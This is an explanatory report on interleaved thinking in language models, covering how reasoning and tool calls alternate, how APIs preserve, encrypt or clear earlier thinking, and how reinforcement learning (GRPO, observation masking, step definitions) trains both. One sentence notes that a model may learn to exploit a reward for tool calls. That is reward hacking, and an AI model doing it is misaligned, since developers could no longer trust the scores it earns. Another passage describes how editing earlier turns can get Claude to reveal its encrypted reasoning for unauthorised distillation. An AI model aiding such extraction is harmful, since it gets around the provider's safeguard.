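# Interleaved thinking and tool calls within one model response

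## Reasoning models, tool calls and two kinds of length

In interleaved thinking, a language model alternates between reasoning in text and calling outside software before it gives its answer. Asked which of two cities had the wetter year, the model might write a few lines about what data it needs, run a web search, read the results, search again for a missing month, and only then reply. The practice spread through commercial AI systems from 2025 on. It combines long reasoning with repeated tool calls, which earlier systems mostly kept separate.

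### The basic parts

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces one token at a time, and each depends on the text before it. A model's context window is the most text it can read at once. The user's question, the model's own writing and anything software inserts all take up room in that window.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. This text, also called thinking or reasoning, is for the model's own use. In an example from *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, the model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The thinking works through Euclid's algorithm (1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, 147 = 7 × 21) to reach 21, and the answer follows as separate text. Harder problems take far more thinking. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models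 gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of thinking tokens, and advises developers who are starting out to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for thinking and output combined. Both companies charge for all the thinking tokens, but users rarely see the thinking in full. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and OpenAI hides the raw text.

Developers produce this behaviour mainly through reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes. They pick problems whose answers a program can verify, such as a maths problem with a known solution or a coding task with tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem and the program scores them. Training then makes the tokens of the better attempts more likely and those of the worse attempts less likely. In the simplest version, nobody scores the intermediate steps. If attempts that double-check their work tend to score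 higher, training favours double-checking, even though no one instructed the model to do it.

By itself, however, a model can only emit tokens. Nathan Lambert illustrates this limit with two requests in *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today’s Agents* (2026), a lecture from a course on how developers train finished models. Without tools, a model asked who the president is today may fail because its knowledge stops at some date, though a single search would fix that. A model asked to rename the papers in a downloads folder and move them elsewhere cannot do so without tools, because it can only describe the changes.

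Tool calls deal with both. The model writes text in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs. The harness, which is the software around the model, recognises this text as a request, carries it out and inserts the result, called the observation, into the text the model reads next. The model then continues generating. The harness also limits which files and services the model can access, and trims the text when the context window fills up. Models behave so differently in different harnesses that Lambert treats every benchmark score as a score for the model and harness together.

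An assistant turn is everything a model produces in response to one user message, including all tool calls and the finished answer. It can span several API responses (separate replies from the model's server), because the server has to hand over each tool call and wait for the result. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task: thinking, tool calls, observations and answer.

### Two lengths

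A model given a conjecture might think for 20,000 tokens, trying one approach, dropping it and finding another before it writes out a proof. Its only action is to answer, and it receives no feedback on that answer.

An agent, meaning a model that uses tools to work towards a goal, might make 50 tool calls while trying to repair a broken piece of software, with 30 or 40 tokens of thought before each. It lists a directory, opens a file, changes a line, runs the program, reads the error message and continues from there. Its thinking adds up to less than 2,000 tokens, a tenth of what went into the proof, but it has also read 50 tool results that it did not write.

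Reasoning length is the number of thinking tokens in a trajectory, and interaction length is the number of tool calls that return observations to the model. The proof has 20,000 thinking tokens and no such calls, while the repair has under 2,000 thinking tokens and 50 such calls.

The total size of a trajectory is a poor measure of reasoning length, because a single web page the model reads can add thousands of tokens that aren't reasoning. Interaction length, which counts calls, doesn't show whether the result of one call could affect the next. *Thought signatures*, Google's developer guide for its Gemini models, gives two examples that each have an interaction length of two. In the first, the user asks for the weather in Paris and London, and the model issues both calls at once and gets both results together. In the second, the user asks the model to check a flight's status and, if the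 flight is delayed, book a taxi for two hours before it. The model checks the flight, reads that it is delayed and leaves at noon, and uses that result to book the taxi for ten.

Interleaved thinking puts both kinds of length inside one response. A single assistant turn can now hold 20,000 tokens of thinking and 50 tool calls, which may look to the user like one long wait. The two lengths may then act as a single quantity, with one control and one set of effects, or they may remain separate.

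The distinction between the two kinds of length matters for a common claim that a long training horizon, meaning long training episodes, makes models more persistent in pursuing goals. The claim's meaning depends on whether length is measured in reasoning or in tool calls. Working through one enormous proof gives a model practice in sustaining a line of thought, while an episode with hundreds of tool calls gives it practice in continuing after attempts have visibly failed. It is far from obvious that these teach the same thing, and episodes of the second kind have become very long. Lambert describes training runs in which one trajectory makes 2 tool calls and another makes 200. For Kimi K3, an open model from July 2026, he reports that a single attempt can span thousands of tool calls.

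### From ReAct to o3

Alternating reasoning with tool calls is older than reasoning models. In *ReAct* (2022), Shunyu Yao and colleagues prompted language models with a few worked examples in which people had typed out their thoughts alongside their actions. They described the method as expanding the agent's set of possible actions from A to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from A, such as a search, is sent to the environment, which returns an observation. An "action" from L is a thought, which changes nothing outside the model but is added to the text that later steps build on. An early form of the two lengths was therefore already present, one for actions from A and one for thoughts from L. According to Lambert, research on reasoning and research on acting were separate before *ReAct*, and he sees the same interleaving in every modern agent.

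Interleaving may not explain ReAct's success in 2022. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) examined the method on tasks such as AlfWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. It attributed the success to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resembled the task, and found that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could reduce performance. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a prompting technique, but it applies less to later systems, which learn from training when to think and when to act and do not need a worked example to imitate. Yao and colleagues had themselves suggested combining their method with reinforcement learning.

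Early training for tool use involved little thinking. As Lambert recounts, *Toolformer* (2023) had a model insert possible tool calls into ordinary text, ran them, kept those whose results made the following text easier to predict, and then trained the model on the text containing the remaining calls. The first reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024, thought at length before answering but didn't search or run code along the way, so reasoning length rose sharply while interaction length stayed at zero.

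Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, could think and call tools, but only in a fixed order. Anthropic's *Extended Thinking with Tool Use*, a set of worked examples for developers, shows the model answering a request for the weather in London and the latest technology news. The model thinks, then calls the weather tool. Without thinking again, it calls the news tool after receiving the weather and writes its answer after receiving the headlines. It would not think again until the user sent a new message, so it had to reason about what to do with the results either before seeing them or in the visible answer.

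Anthropic's workaround, in March 2025, was a "think" tool, which gave the model a place to write down reasoning in the middle of a response and fetched nothing from outside. Calls to it look like actions in a simple count of tool calls, but by the definitions above they belong to reasoning length. Anthropic recommended the tool for long chains of tool calls in which each step depends on the last, and tested it on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations with policies to follow and a database to query and change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate rose from 0.370 to 0.570 on the airline tasks and from 0.783 to 0.812 on the retail tasks, where the policy is simpler.

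The airline figure comes from using the tool together with a prompt that contained examples of how to reason about customers' requests. Without that prompt, the tool did about as well as ordinary thinking before the response, and Anthropic did not report a test of ordinary thinking with the prompt. The figure is therefore weak evidence about how much the placement of the thinking matters. Anthropic also found no gain from the tool when a task needed only one call, or several calls at once. This is probably more informative, because in those cases the model has no intermediate result to consider before choosing its next action.

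OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025. In its launch statement, *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini*, OpenAI (2025) called them its first reasoning models that could use and combine every tool in ChatGPT, including web search, Python and image generation. It had used reinforcement learning to train both models to use tools and "to reason about when to use them". In OpenAI's example, a user asks how summer energy usage in California will compare with last year's. The model can search for public utility data, write Python code to build a forecast, draw a graph and explain the main factors behind the prediction. If a search turns up something unexpected, the model can change course and search again. Both models could also rotate or zoom into an uploaded picture as part of their reasoning. OpenAI said most answers took less than a minute.

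OpenAI's product announcement for o3 does not describe the tasks, the rewards or the length of the training episodes. Besides adding tools, OpenAI reported that it had raised both the computing power for reinforcement learning and the amount of thinking at the time of use by another order of magnitude. Comparing o3 with o1 therefore cannot separate the effect of longer reasoning from the effect of tools.

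### From an option to the default

Anthropic offered interleaved thinking as an option with Claude 4 in May 2025. Developers had to add a special header to their requests, and Anthropic still requires this on older models where the developer sets the thinking budget manually. Developers largely no longer have this choice on current models, which use what Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. The model determines when and how deeply to think, and interleaving is automatic on every model that supports adaptive thinking. Developers cannot turn thinking off at all on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model, does not interleave.

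Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that switches off the thinking at the start but keeps short progress notes between tool calls, which is nearly the reverse of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behaviour. Anthropic distinguishes these notes from interleaved thinking because the model writes them for the person watching.

Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide that covers models up to Gemini 3.8, similarly shows thoughts and tool calls as steps in one chronological list. The guide predates Gemini 4 Carbon, so it does not show how that model arranges its thinking. Google's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available for developers* (10 November 2026) presents Carbon as the company's strongest model and advertises its "long-horizon capabilities".

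OpenAI now uses the term "interleaved thinking" and gives GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as examples of models that can think between tool calls. It recommends the newer GPT-6.2 Astra for most reasoning work, though its guide does not separately address interleaving in that model. OpenAI is retiring o4-mini and o3, its first models to think between tool calls. API access to o4-mini ends on 23 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. OpenAI has also deprecated o3, removed it from ChatGPT, and will end API access to it on 11 December 2026, with GPT-6.1 Sol as the recommended replacement.

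## How a response pauses for a tool and resumes

Suppose a user asks a Claude model for the weather in Paris, and the developer has supplied one tool, a weather lookup. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* traces this request. The developer's program, which acts as the harness, sends Anthropic's server the question and a description of the tool, including its name, its purpose and the input it needs, a city. The model writes some thinking about what the user wants, then writes a tool call that names the lookup and gives "Paris" as the input, and then stops generating. The server returns the thinking and the call to the program, with a code showing that the model stopped to use a tool.

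The program reads the call and only then queries a weather service, which returns a temperature of 88°F. It then sends the model a second request containing the original question, the model's unchanged thinking and call, and the result tagged with the call's identifier. The model reads this request and continues with its answer, that it is 88°F (31°C) in Paris.

If the model had needed another lookup, it would have written a second call instead of the answer, and the program would have repeated the process. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the program's job as a loop in which it runs the tool and sends back the result for as long as responses stop for a tool. The model receives the tool's description and results but never the code that produces those results.

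After the tool runs, the program sends a second request containing the earlier text and the tool's result. The model predicts the next token from all of it, much as it would have without a break. Anthropic describes this as the model pausing its response, but no process stays suspended between the requests. OpenAI describes each request to its own models as independent and stateless. Servers can cache their work on the earlier text to avoid repeating it. Only the text carries the line of thought from one request to the next, so if the program leaves something out and the server has no copy, the model has no memory of it.

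The model produces its thinking, tool calls and answers as one stream of tokens, separated by special markers. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, for instance, labels its chain of thought "analysis". It labels notes that introduce a tool call to the user "commentary", according to OpenAI's specification, which a user quotes in *Errors in chat template compared to spec*. Software then uses the markers to sort the stream into the separate blocks that developers receive.

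### The same question with and without interleaving

Anthropic illustrates the effect of interleaving with an example in which a user asks for the total revenue from 150 units at $50 each, and how it compares with the company's average monthly revenue. The model has a calculator and a database.

| API response | Without interleaved thinking | With interleaved thinking |
|---|---|---|
| First | Thinks that it should multiply 150 by 50 and then check the database; calls the calculator | Thinks that it should multiply first; calls the calculator |
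| Second, after the result 7,500 | Queries the database with no new thinking | Thinks that it now needs the average for comparison; queries the database |
| Third, after the result 5,200 | Writes the answer with no new thinking | Works out that $7,500 is 44% above $5,200; writes the answer |

The answer is the same in both columns. The model makes two calls in each, so interaction length is two and only reasoning length differs. Anthropic points out that interleaving changes where thinking appears but doesn't affect whether one tool call can follow another.

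The example suits the older arrangement fairly well because the database query doesn't depend on the calculator's result. The model can plan both calls in advance, and could even have issued them at once. If the database had returned an error, or an average per year when the user asked about months, a model without interleaving would have had to choose its next call without first reasoning about what went wrong. Even in this example, calculating the 44% is slightly harder without interleaving, because the model has to get the division right while writing the sentence that reports it.

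### What counts as one response

The developer receives three API responses to the revenue question, but the user sees one answer, and Anthropic treats the three responses as a single assistant turn. The message format obscures this because every tool result has the user role, even though the user has typed nothing since the original question.

A developer cannot switch thinking on or off in the middle of an assistant turn. If a program changes the setting between a tool call and its result, the server disables thinking for that request without raising an error. A developer who mistook the three API responses for three separate exchanges could therefore lose the interleaving without noticing.

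OpenAI's Responses API, which the company recommends for reasoning models, divides a turn in much the same way. In an April code example, OpenAI (2025) had a model look up a city's internal ID by calling a function that ran on the developer's side. The program returned the function's output with two identifiers, one for the call and one for the previous response. OpenAI stores responses for 30 days by default, so its server can use the previous response's identifier to retrieve the earlier messages and reasoning. A developer who doesn't want OpenAI to store responses can instead send back every item of the earlier output. Either way, OpenAI wants the reasoning to accompany the function's output so that the model can resume reasoning where it stopped.

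GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 may write a short note to the user before a tool call, such as "I'll inspect the logs." OpenAI has developers label these notes as commentary and label the finished answer separately. It warns that if a program drops the labels when it sends the conversation history back, the model may treat an earlier note as a final answer and stop too soon.

Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and code execution on its own servers, so the developer's program doesn't have to run these tools or return their results. As Anthropic's *Server tools* explains, the call and its result both appear in one API response, and the model may search, read and search again several times before the developer receives anything. The server limits the number of rounds. When a turn reaches the limit, the server returns the unfinished response, and the developer's program sends it straight back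 so that the model can continue.

The model may also ask at once for a web page, which Anthropic's server would fetch, and a command on the developer's computer. The server then returns both calls without fetching the page. The developer's program runs the command and sends back the result, which the server attaches to what Anthropic calls the "still-open assistant turn". The server then fetches the page and lets the model continue, so the request for the page and the page itself appear in different API responses.

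The number of API responses mostly reflects how often control passed to the developer's program. Three web searches made one after another typically take four API responses with the developer's own search tool and one with Anthropic's. Interaction length is three in both cases, because the model has seen the results of three searches. A count of API responses therefore depends partly on where the tools run, as well as on how much the model interacts.

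### Keeping or discarding earlier thinking

Each request contains the history again, so a program or server can choose how much of the model's earlier thinking to include. The Chinese AI company MiniMax set out the options formally in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report on a family of models that it built for agents. It writes a trajectory as

τ = (r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, …)

where rₜ is the thinking at step t, aₜ is the action (usually a tool call) and oₜ is the observation that comes back. MiniMax calls each of these steps a turn, so many of its turns can fit inside one assistant turn in Anthropic's sense. Let Hₜ be the history that the model can read at step t, and let ⊕ mean "with this added at the end". If the program keeps the reasoning, the history grows as

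Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ⊕ assistant(rₜ, aₜ) ⊕ tool(oₜ)

and if it drops the reasoning, the history grows as

Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ ⊕ assistant(aₜ) ⊕ tool(oₜ).

The two rules differ only in that one omits rₜ. In the revenue example, the model's context at the last step contains the question, both calls and both results under either rule. It also contains the model's two earlier pieces of thinking if the program has kept them.

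MiniMax interleaves thinking with tool calls and keeps the reasoning from earlier steps. It contrasts this approach with two alternatives. In front-loaded reasoning, the model does all its thinking before it acts, like Claude in the table's middle column, and cannot adapt to what it finds. In stateless reasoning, the model thinks afresh at every step but never sees its earlier thinking. Stateless reasoning is easy to mistake for MiniMax's approach because the logs of both show thinking, a call, a result and more thinking.

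MiniMax objects that the stateless version makes the model work out its constraints and partial conclusions again at every step, and that the model drifts as it does so. For example, an agent repairing a program might rule out a possible cause at step 3 by reasoning alone, so no tool call records the decision. By step 10, with that thinking gone, the agent could make several calls to investigate the same cause.

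### MiniMax's ablation

MiniMax tested this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its contribution. It removed the thinking from the earlier steps before each new one. Its 2026 report describes consistent gains from keeping the thinking but gives no figures. MiniMax gave figures in a post on 3 November 2025 (MiniMax, 2025), which it wrote a week after launching M2 because developers were running the model in programs that discarded its thinking. Many used OpenAI's older Chat Completions format, which had no way to send reasoning back. Others used Anthropic's format, which did, but still left the thinking out.

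| Benchmark | Type of task | Thinking kept | Thinking discarded | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| τ²-Bench | Simulated customer service | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | Questions for a general assistant with tools | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | Search questions | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

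These effects are large for a change that leaves the model untouched, though MiniMax doesn't report how many runs each score is based on or how much the scores vary. The 2026 report lists deep search and software engineering as areas with particularly large gains, but in the 2025 figures software engineering has the smallest gain by a clear margin. The later claim may be based on newer models or other benchmarks.

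The figures are less clear evidence about persistence in general, because MiniMax removed the thinking from a model that had been trained with it. M2's training examples alternated thinking with actions and observations in a single trajectory, so a history of tool calls with no thinking between them may be unfamiliar to it. M2 could do worse for that reason alone, even if the task didn't require anything in the missing thinking.

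Anthropic publishes standard formats for common tools, such as running commands and editing files. It reports that Claude uses them more reliably than a custom tool that does the same thing, because its training included those exact formats. If changing a tool's description can make a model somewhat less reliable, removing every thought from its history probably can too.

Other evidence suggests that the lost content matters too. Software repair lost only 2.2 points, even though it also takes many steps and so leaves many gaps in the history. If unfamiliarity were the whole explanation, the loss should have been much larger. It was small perhaps because much of the model's progress in software repair survives outside its thinking, in the edited files and test results. Anthropic also warns developers that dropping thinking can significantly increase the number of tokens its recent models then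 write. The models may be working out lost conclusions again, although Anthropic gives no figures and confusion could also lengthen the output.

M2 was also less used to unaltered histories than the objection implies. During reinforcement learning, MiniMax treated trimming and rewriting the context as part of the environment, so the model could encounter altered histories in training. MiniMax doesn't say how often this happened, or whether any of the changes removed only thinking. When it later tested M2.7 on BrowseComp, its harness dropped all earlier replies and tool results once a run had used 30% of the maximum context, which would be about 58,000 tokens of M2's native 192,000. M2.7 still scored 77.8, which shows that it can recover from losing its history. But this is weak evidence of how it handles a history of tool calls without the thinking behind them, because a wiped history looks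 like the start of a task, which is familiar to any model.

MiniMax's figures are good evidence that developers who use M2 should send the thinking back, but much weaker evidence that a model trained from the start to work without its earlier thinking would be a worse agent. A cleaner experiment would be to train a second model with its earlier thinking discarded throughout, then compare the two models, each under the conditions it was trained in. MiniMax reports no such experiment, but I would expect it to show a smaller gap.

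### After the next user message

A second boundary comes when the user replies. If the user asks about revenue and then about profit, the model may or may not still have access to its thinking about revenue. Early reasoning models generally lost it. A developer's question on OpenAI's forum, *Responses API Context Management*, quotes the company's guidance from the time, which said that the model did not see reasoning from an older turn even if the developer sent it.

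Both companies have since changed their defaults. Anthropic now keeps the thinking from all earlier assistant turns on Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, and every Fable and Mythos model. On older Opus and Sonnet models, and on Haiku models up to 4.5, the server keeps only the current turn's thinking and removes it when a new user message arrives. OpenAI made the same change with its GPT-5.6 models, which by default receive the available reasoning from earlier turns.

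Anthropic says it keeps the thinking because doing so does not hurt performance and lets the server reuse more of its cached work. The thinking does take up space in the context window. OpenAI lets developers return to the older behaviour on supported models when the earlier reasoning is no longer useful.

### Thinking that developers carry but cannot read

Developers have to send back thinking that the companies don't want them to read, so Anthropic encrypts it. Each block of thinking carries a signature, a long string that contains the full encrypted reasoning. The readable part of the block is a summary or, by default on recent models, empty. When the program sends the block back, the server decrypts the signature and puts the original thinking into the model's prompt. The server ignores any text a developer adds to the empty readable part. OpenAI also returns encrypted reasoning when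 it isn't storing the conversation.

OpenAI reports the exact number of reasoning tokens for each response, so outside researchers can measure the reasoning's length, but they cannot see whether the thinking at step 30 builds on the thinking at step 3.

In 2026 Anthropic added a further restriction, described in its support article *Preserved thinking*. The server now checks that nothing before a block of thinking has changed since the model produced that block. The check covers the developer's standing instructions, the list of tools and all earlier messages. If anything has changed, the server rejects the request unless the developer has chosen to have the affected thinking removed. The rule applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic enforces it by default only for accounts created on or after 31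 August 2026.

The purpose is to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. A user could edit the conversation before an encrypted block to get Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. Anthropic says large-scale distillation campaigns commonly alter earlier turns this way.

Ordinary programs alter them too. Anthropic's developer guide, *Preserved thinking*, lists several changes that make the check fail, including updating the date in the standing instructions, shortening old tool results, and adding a reminder that the program later deletes. Changing a date near the top of a conversation invalidates all the thinking after it. OpenAI introduced a similar check with GPT-6.2, but its server removes the affected reasoning and continues. OpenAI's check is also more lenient about deletions, since removing a whole item doesn't by itself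 trigger it.

Switching models can also cause thinking to be lost. Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read thinking from Claude Fable 5.1, so if a program moves a conversation from Fable to Opus to save money, the server drops Fable's thinking without returning an error. Opus still receives the tool calls and results, but has to infer why the calls were made. The encrypted thinking blocks stay in the developer's records, and Fable can read them again if the conversation returns to it.

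### Clearing and summarising

Long tasks eventually fill the context window. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that clears the oldest tool results first and leaves placeholders to show the model where results were removed. Developers can also have the server clear old thinking, which frees space but reduces continuity. Compaction, a more drastic method, replaces older parts of the history with a summary. The check on earlier messages has made developers more dependent on Anthropic's own version of compaction, because rewriting the history with their own program may invalidate the thinking that follows.

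The model loses different information under each method. For example, a repair agent might open a long settings file and note in its thinking that line 212 sets the wrong time limit and that the network is not the problem. If the server clears the file's contents, the agent still has its conclusions and can reopen the file. If the server clears the thinking, the agent still has the file but must find the error again. It may also return to investigating the network, since no file or test result records why it stopped. A summary might keep the finding about the time limit but omit the one about the network, and the agent couldn't tell that anything was missing.

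Removing context can still improve performance. Anthropic argues that clearing it helps the model concentrate on relevant material, and OpenAI's *API deployment checklist* warns that old logs, failed attempts and stale details crowd out what the model needs. This doesn't really contradict MiniMax's ablation, which removed all earlier thinking at every step, whether or not it was useful. MiniMax's own BrowseComp harness cleared the history when it grew too long.

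### Thinking that accumulates across actions

A line of thought can run across many tool calls only if the harness keeps the agent's earlier thinking. The agent from the previous section makes 50 tool calls and writes about 35 tokens of thought before each, so by the last call it has written roughly 1,700 tokens of earlier thinking. If the harness has kept those tokens, the agent can read them all when deciding what to do, and its fiftieth thought can extend or correct its first. Otherwise, it starts each time from only the record of calls and results, and no line of thought runs longer than about 35 tokens.

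Two runs can have the same reasoning length and the same interaction length but differ in whether thinking persists between actions. If it persists, reasoning spread over 50 actions can work as one long chain of thought with observations inserted, and reasoning length becomes a property of the whole assistant turn. If thinking restarts at every action, the same amount of reasoning is divided into 50 short chains.

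Interaction length is still distinct from reasoning length, because any of the 50 observations can show that the accumulated reasoning is wrong. A model working on a proof without tools never receives such a correction, however continuous its chain of thought.

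## How one reward trains both thinking and tool calls

Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly after 2,000 tokens of thinking and eight web searches. Developers often have only the correctness of the answer to train on, with no scores for individual searches or lines of thinking. Training has to use this one score for the whole trajectory to change how the model produces each token. The simplest methods treat the tokens of a thought and the tokens of a search request the same way, so they appear to make no distinction between the length of the thinking and the number of searches.

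### From a score to a change in the model

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, set out the standard mathematics. The model receives a problem x and writes a trajectory y, and a verifier returns a reward r(x, y). Training looks for the model settings θ that give the highest average reward:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

A verifier that returns only "right" or "wrong" gives no hint of how to change θ. Policy-gradient methods therefore estimate the direction of improvement from the model's own attempts:

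∇J(θ) = E[Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

Here π is the probability the model gave token yₜ after everything before it, and ∇ log π is the change in θ that makes this token more likely. Aₜ is the token's advantage, which measures how much better the attempt did than expected. The sign of Aₜ determines whether the update makes the token more or less likely.

The size of the change also depends on the probability π that the model already gave the token. The change to a token's score is proportional to 1 − π, so with the same advantage, a token with a probability of 0.5 gets fifty times the change of one with 0.99. Training can therefore have a large effect on the word at which the model either starts a search or goes on thinking, but it hardly changes the closing bracket of a tool call, which is already almost certain.

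The advantage can simply be the reward. A more common choice is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same problem and each attempt's advantage comes from comparing it with the others:

A = (reward − group's mean reward) / (group's standard deviation + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Comparing attempts within a group corrects for difficulty, since a success on a problem the model usually fails gets a larger advantage than a success on an easy one.

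Adding tools does not change the objective. Cheng and colleagues treat reasoning without tools as the special case in which the model is not allowed to run code. They reward only correct answers, not tool calls, because a bonus for calls is hard to tune and the model may learn to exploit it. *ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to run Python while solving maths problems, likewise gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 otherwise, with no separate reward for code that runs.

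### Leaving tool results out of the loss

A trajectory with tool calls contains text that the model did not write. Training usually leaves this text out of the loss, the quantity that the training software minimises to raise J. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models to search Wikipedia while reasoning. They gave each token an indicator I(yₜ), which is 1 if the model generated the token and 0 if the search engine supplied it. Only tokens with an indicator of 1 count towards the loss. The model still reads the search results, so they affect what it writes afterwards.

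This masking follows from how a trajectory's probability is calculated. That probability is the product of the model's probability for each token it wrote and the environment's probability of returning each observation. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms don't depend on the model's settings θ, so their gradient is zero and they drop out. As Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization*, observations condition later generation but contribute no policy gradient.

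Without the mask, every success would train the model to generate the retrieved page. *Can Compact Language Models Search Like Agents?* (2025) argues that the model should instead learn when and how to search.

Three experiments removed the mask to measure its effect. Jin and colleagues found that their model's average score on seven question-answering benchmarks fell from 0.431 to 0.343, with a drop on every benchmark. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trained models with a simulated search engine, reported a much smaller fall, from 36.07 to 34.53 out of 100, and no change on two of its seven benchmarks. In *Tool-Star* (2025), where the model had several tools, the reward quickly fell to −1. Results were worse without the mask in all three experiments, but the size of the effect depended on the set-up.

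In *SSRL* (2025), the model had no search engine and generated the "retrieved" information from its own memory. The derivation above gives no reason to mask tokens the model generated itself, yet masking them still improved performance. Part of the benefit of masking must therefore have another cause. Long passages of factual text may outweigh, during training, the shorter passages in which the model chooses what to search for.

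Masks are also easy to get wrong. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning with small budgets, has a chapter on a masking bug that "silently kills" training on example trajectories.

### Four attempts at one problem

If a group of four attempts at one problem earns rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5. Ignoring ε, each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and each failure has (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. Rewards of +1 and −1, as in *ReTool*, would give the same advantages after this normalisation.

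Of the two successful attempts, one has 6,000 thinking tokens and no tool calls. The other has 2,000 thinking tokens, 400 tokens of tool calls and 12,000 tokens of observations. The mask removes the observations. GRPO then gives the same advantage, +1, to each of the 6,000 tokens in the first attempt and each of the remaining 2,400 in the second, whether the token is part of a thought, a search query or a line of Python.

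The advantage calculation has no variable for the number of calls, which is strong evidence that training ignores the distinction between the two lengths. If the second model had written 400 more thinking tokens instead of making its calls and still been right, its advantages would have been the same.

Equal advantages do not guarantee equal weight, however. The version of GRPO that Jin and colleagues use divides each attempt's total by the number of tokens the model generated in it. A token in the attempt with tools counts for 1/2,400 of that attempt and a token in the other for 1/6,000, so the token in the attempt with tools has 2.5 times the weight. The formula in *The MiniMax-M2 Series* divides by the number of tokens in the whole group. Every token then has the same weight, and the long attempt has 2.5 times the total influence of the short one. Dividing by an attempt's own length also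 reduces the penalty on each token of a long failure. According to Verma, work on a variant called Dr. GRPO identified and removed a bias towards length in the original method.

Neither formula separates thinking from tool calls. Both count generated tokens, and they tend to treat attempts that use tools differently only because those attempts tend to contain fewer generated tokens.

The masked observations still affect what the model learns. After a search, training adjusts the probability of the next thought given what the search returned. The model therefore learns from the attempt with tools how to respond to text it did not choose, including error messages and irrelevant pages. It cannot learn this from the attempt without tools, even though both attempts have the same advantage.

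A single reward can also make responses shorter while tool use rises. Feng and colleagues tested their model on competition maths problems at different points in training. Average responses shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, while the share of responses containing code rose to nearly 98%. They attribute the shorter responses mainly to code replacing long calculations by hand. If calls appear more often in successes than in failures, the tokens that start them receive more +1s than −1s, so the model calls tools more even without a separate reward for doing so.

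Jin and colleagues, by contrast, saw responses shrink during the first 100 training steps and then grow. The growth came partly from the model searching more often, since retrieved text counted toward response length.

### What counts as a step

Reinforcement learning describes an episode as a series of steps. At each step, the agent takes an action in its current state and reaches a new state. With language models, researchers use at least three definitions of a step, and the number of steps in an episode depends on the definition.

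*Turn-PPO* (2025) describes the most widely used definition, in which every token is an action. While the model writes, each new state is the old text plus the new token, so nothing about it is uncertain. When a tool returns a result, the state grows by a block of text that the model could not fully predict.

MiniMax defines a step as one completion, meaning everything the model writes before control passes to the environment. A completion can contain thinking, a tool call, a request to trim the context, a message to another agent, or several of these. Because an action ends where the model's output ends, observations are part of the next step's state, not part of an action, and don't need to be masked.

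A third definition counts only actions on the environment. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026), an action is an operation that the environment can carry out. In the format *SAPO* (2026) uses for simulated household tasks, each response contains some thinking and one command, and only the command reaches the environment. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on an agent model called ROME, groups tokens into "interaction chunks" because the vast majority of tokens have no effect outside the model.

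The proof and the software repair from the start of this report come out very differently under the three definitions:

| A step is | Proof: 20,000 thinking tokens, no calls | Repair: 50 calls, about 35 thinking tokens before each |
|---|---|---|
| One token | About 20,000 steps, plus the written proof | About 1,750 steps, plus the text of the calls and answer |
| One completion | 1 step | 51 steps |
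| One environment action | 0 steps | 50 steps |

The proof is much the longer episode in tokens, but it is only one completion, the minimum for an episode. *SeeUPO* (2026) points out that when each completion counts as one step, a task with a single response becomes a contextual bandit, a problem with one decision, one payoff and no later states to plan for. By this count, even a model trained entirely on enormous proofs has a training horizon of one step.

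Completions and actions also don't always correspond one to one. Google's paired request for the weather in Paris and London is one completion with two actions, and the answer comes in a second completion.

The definition of a step does not determine which tokens are trained. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* uses "action" only for operations on the environment, but its loss still covers the thinking. Under plain GRPO, the definition has no effect on the advantages, because every generated token in a response gets the same advantage regardless of how the tokens are grouped into steps.

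It does matter for methods that estimate progress during an attempt. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second model, the critic, to predict the eventual reward from each state, so advantages can vary within an attempt. *Turn-PPO* argues that the sudden jumps at tool results add noise to a critic that works token by token, and proposes estimating advantages once per turn. In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, an ordinary token-level critic brought no reliable benefit. PPO scored well above GRPO with one of their four models (0.431 against 0.350) and slightly below it with the other three.

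### Discounting by step or by token

The choice of what counts as a step also matters when training discounts later rewards. Reinforcement learning often multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step between an action and the reward. Early actions then receive less credit for a success many steps later.

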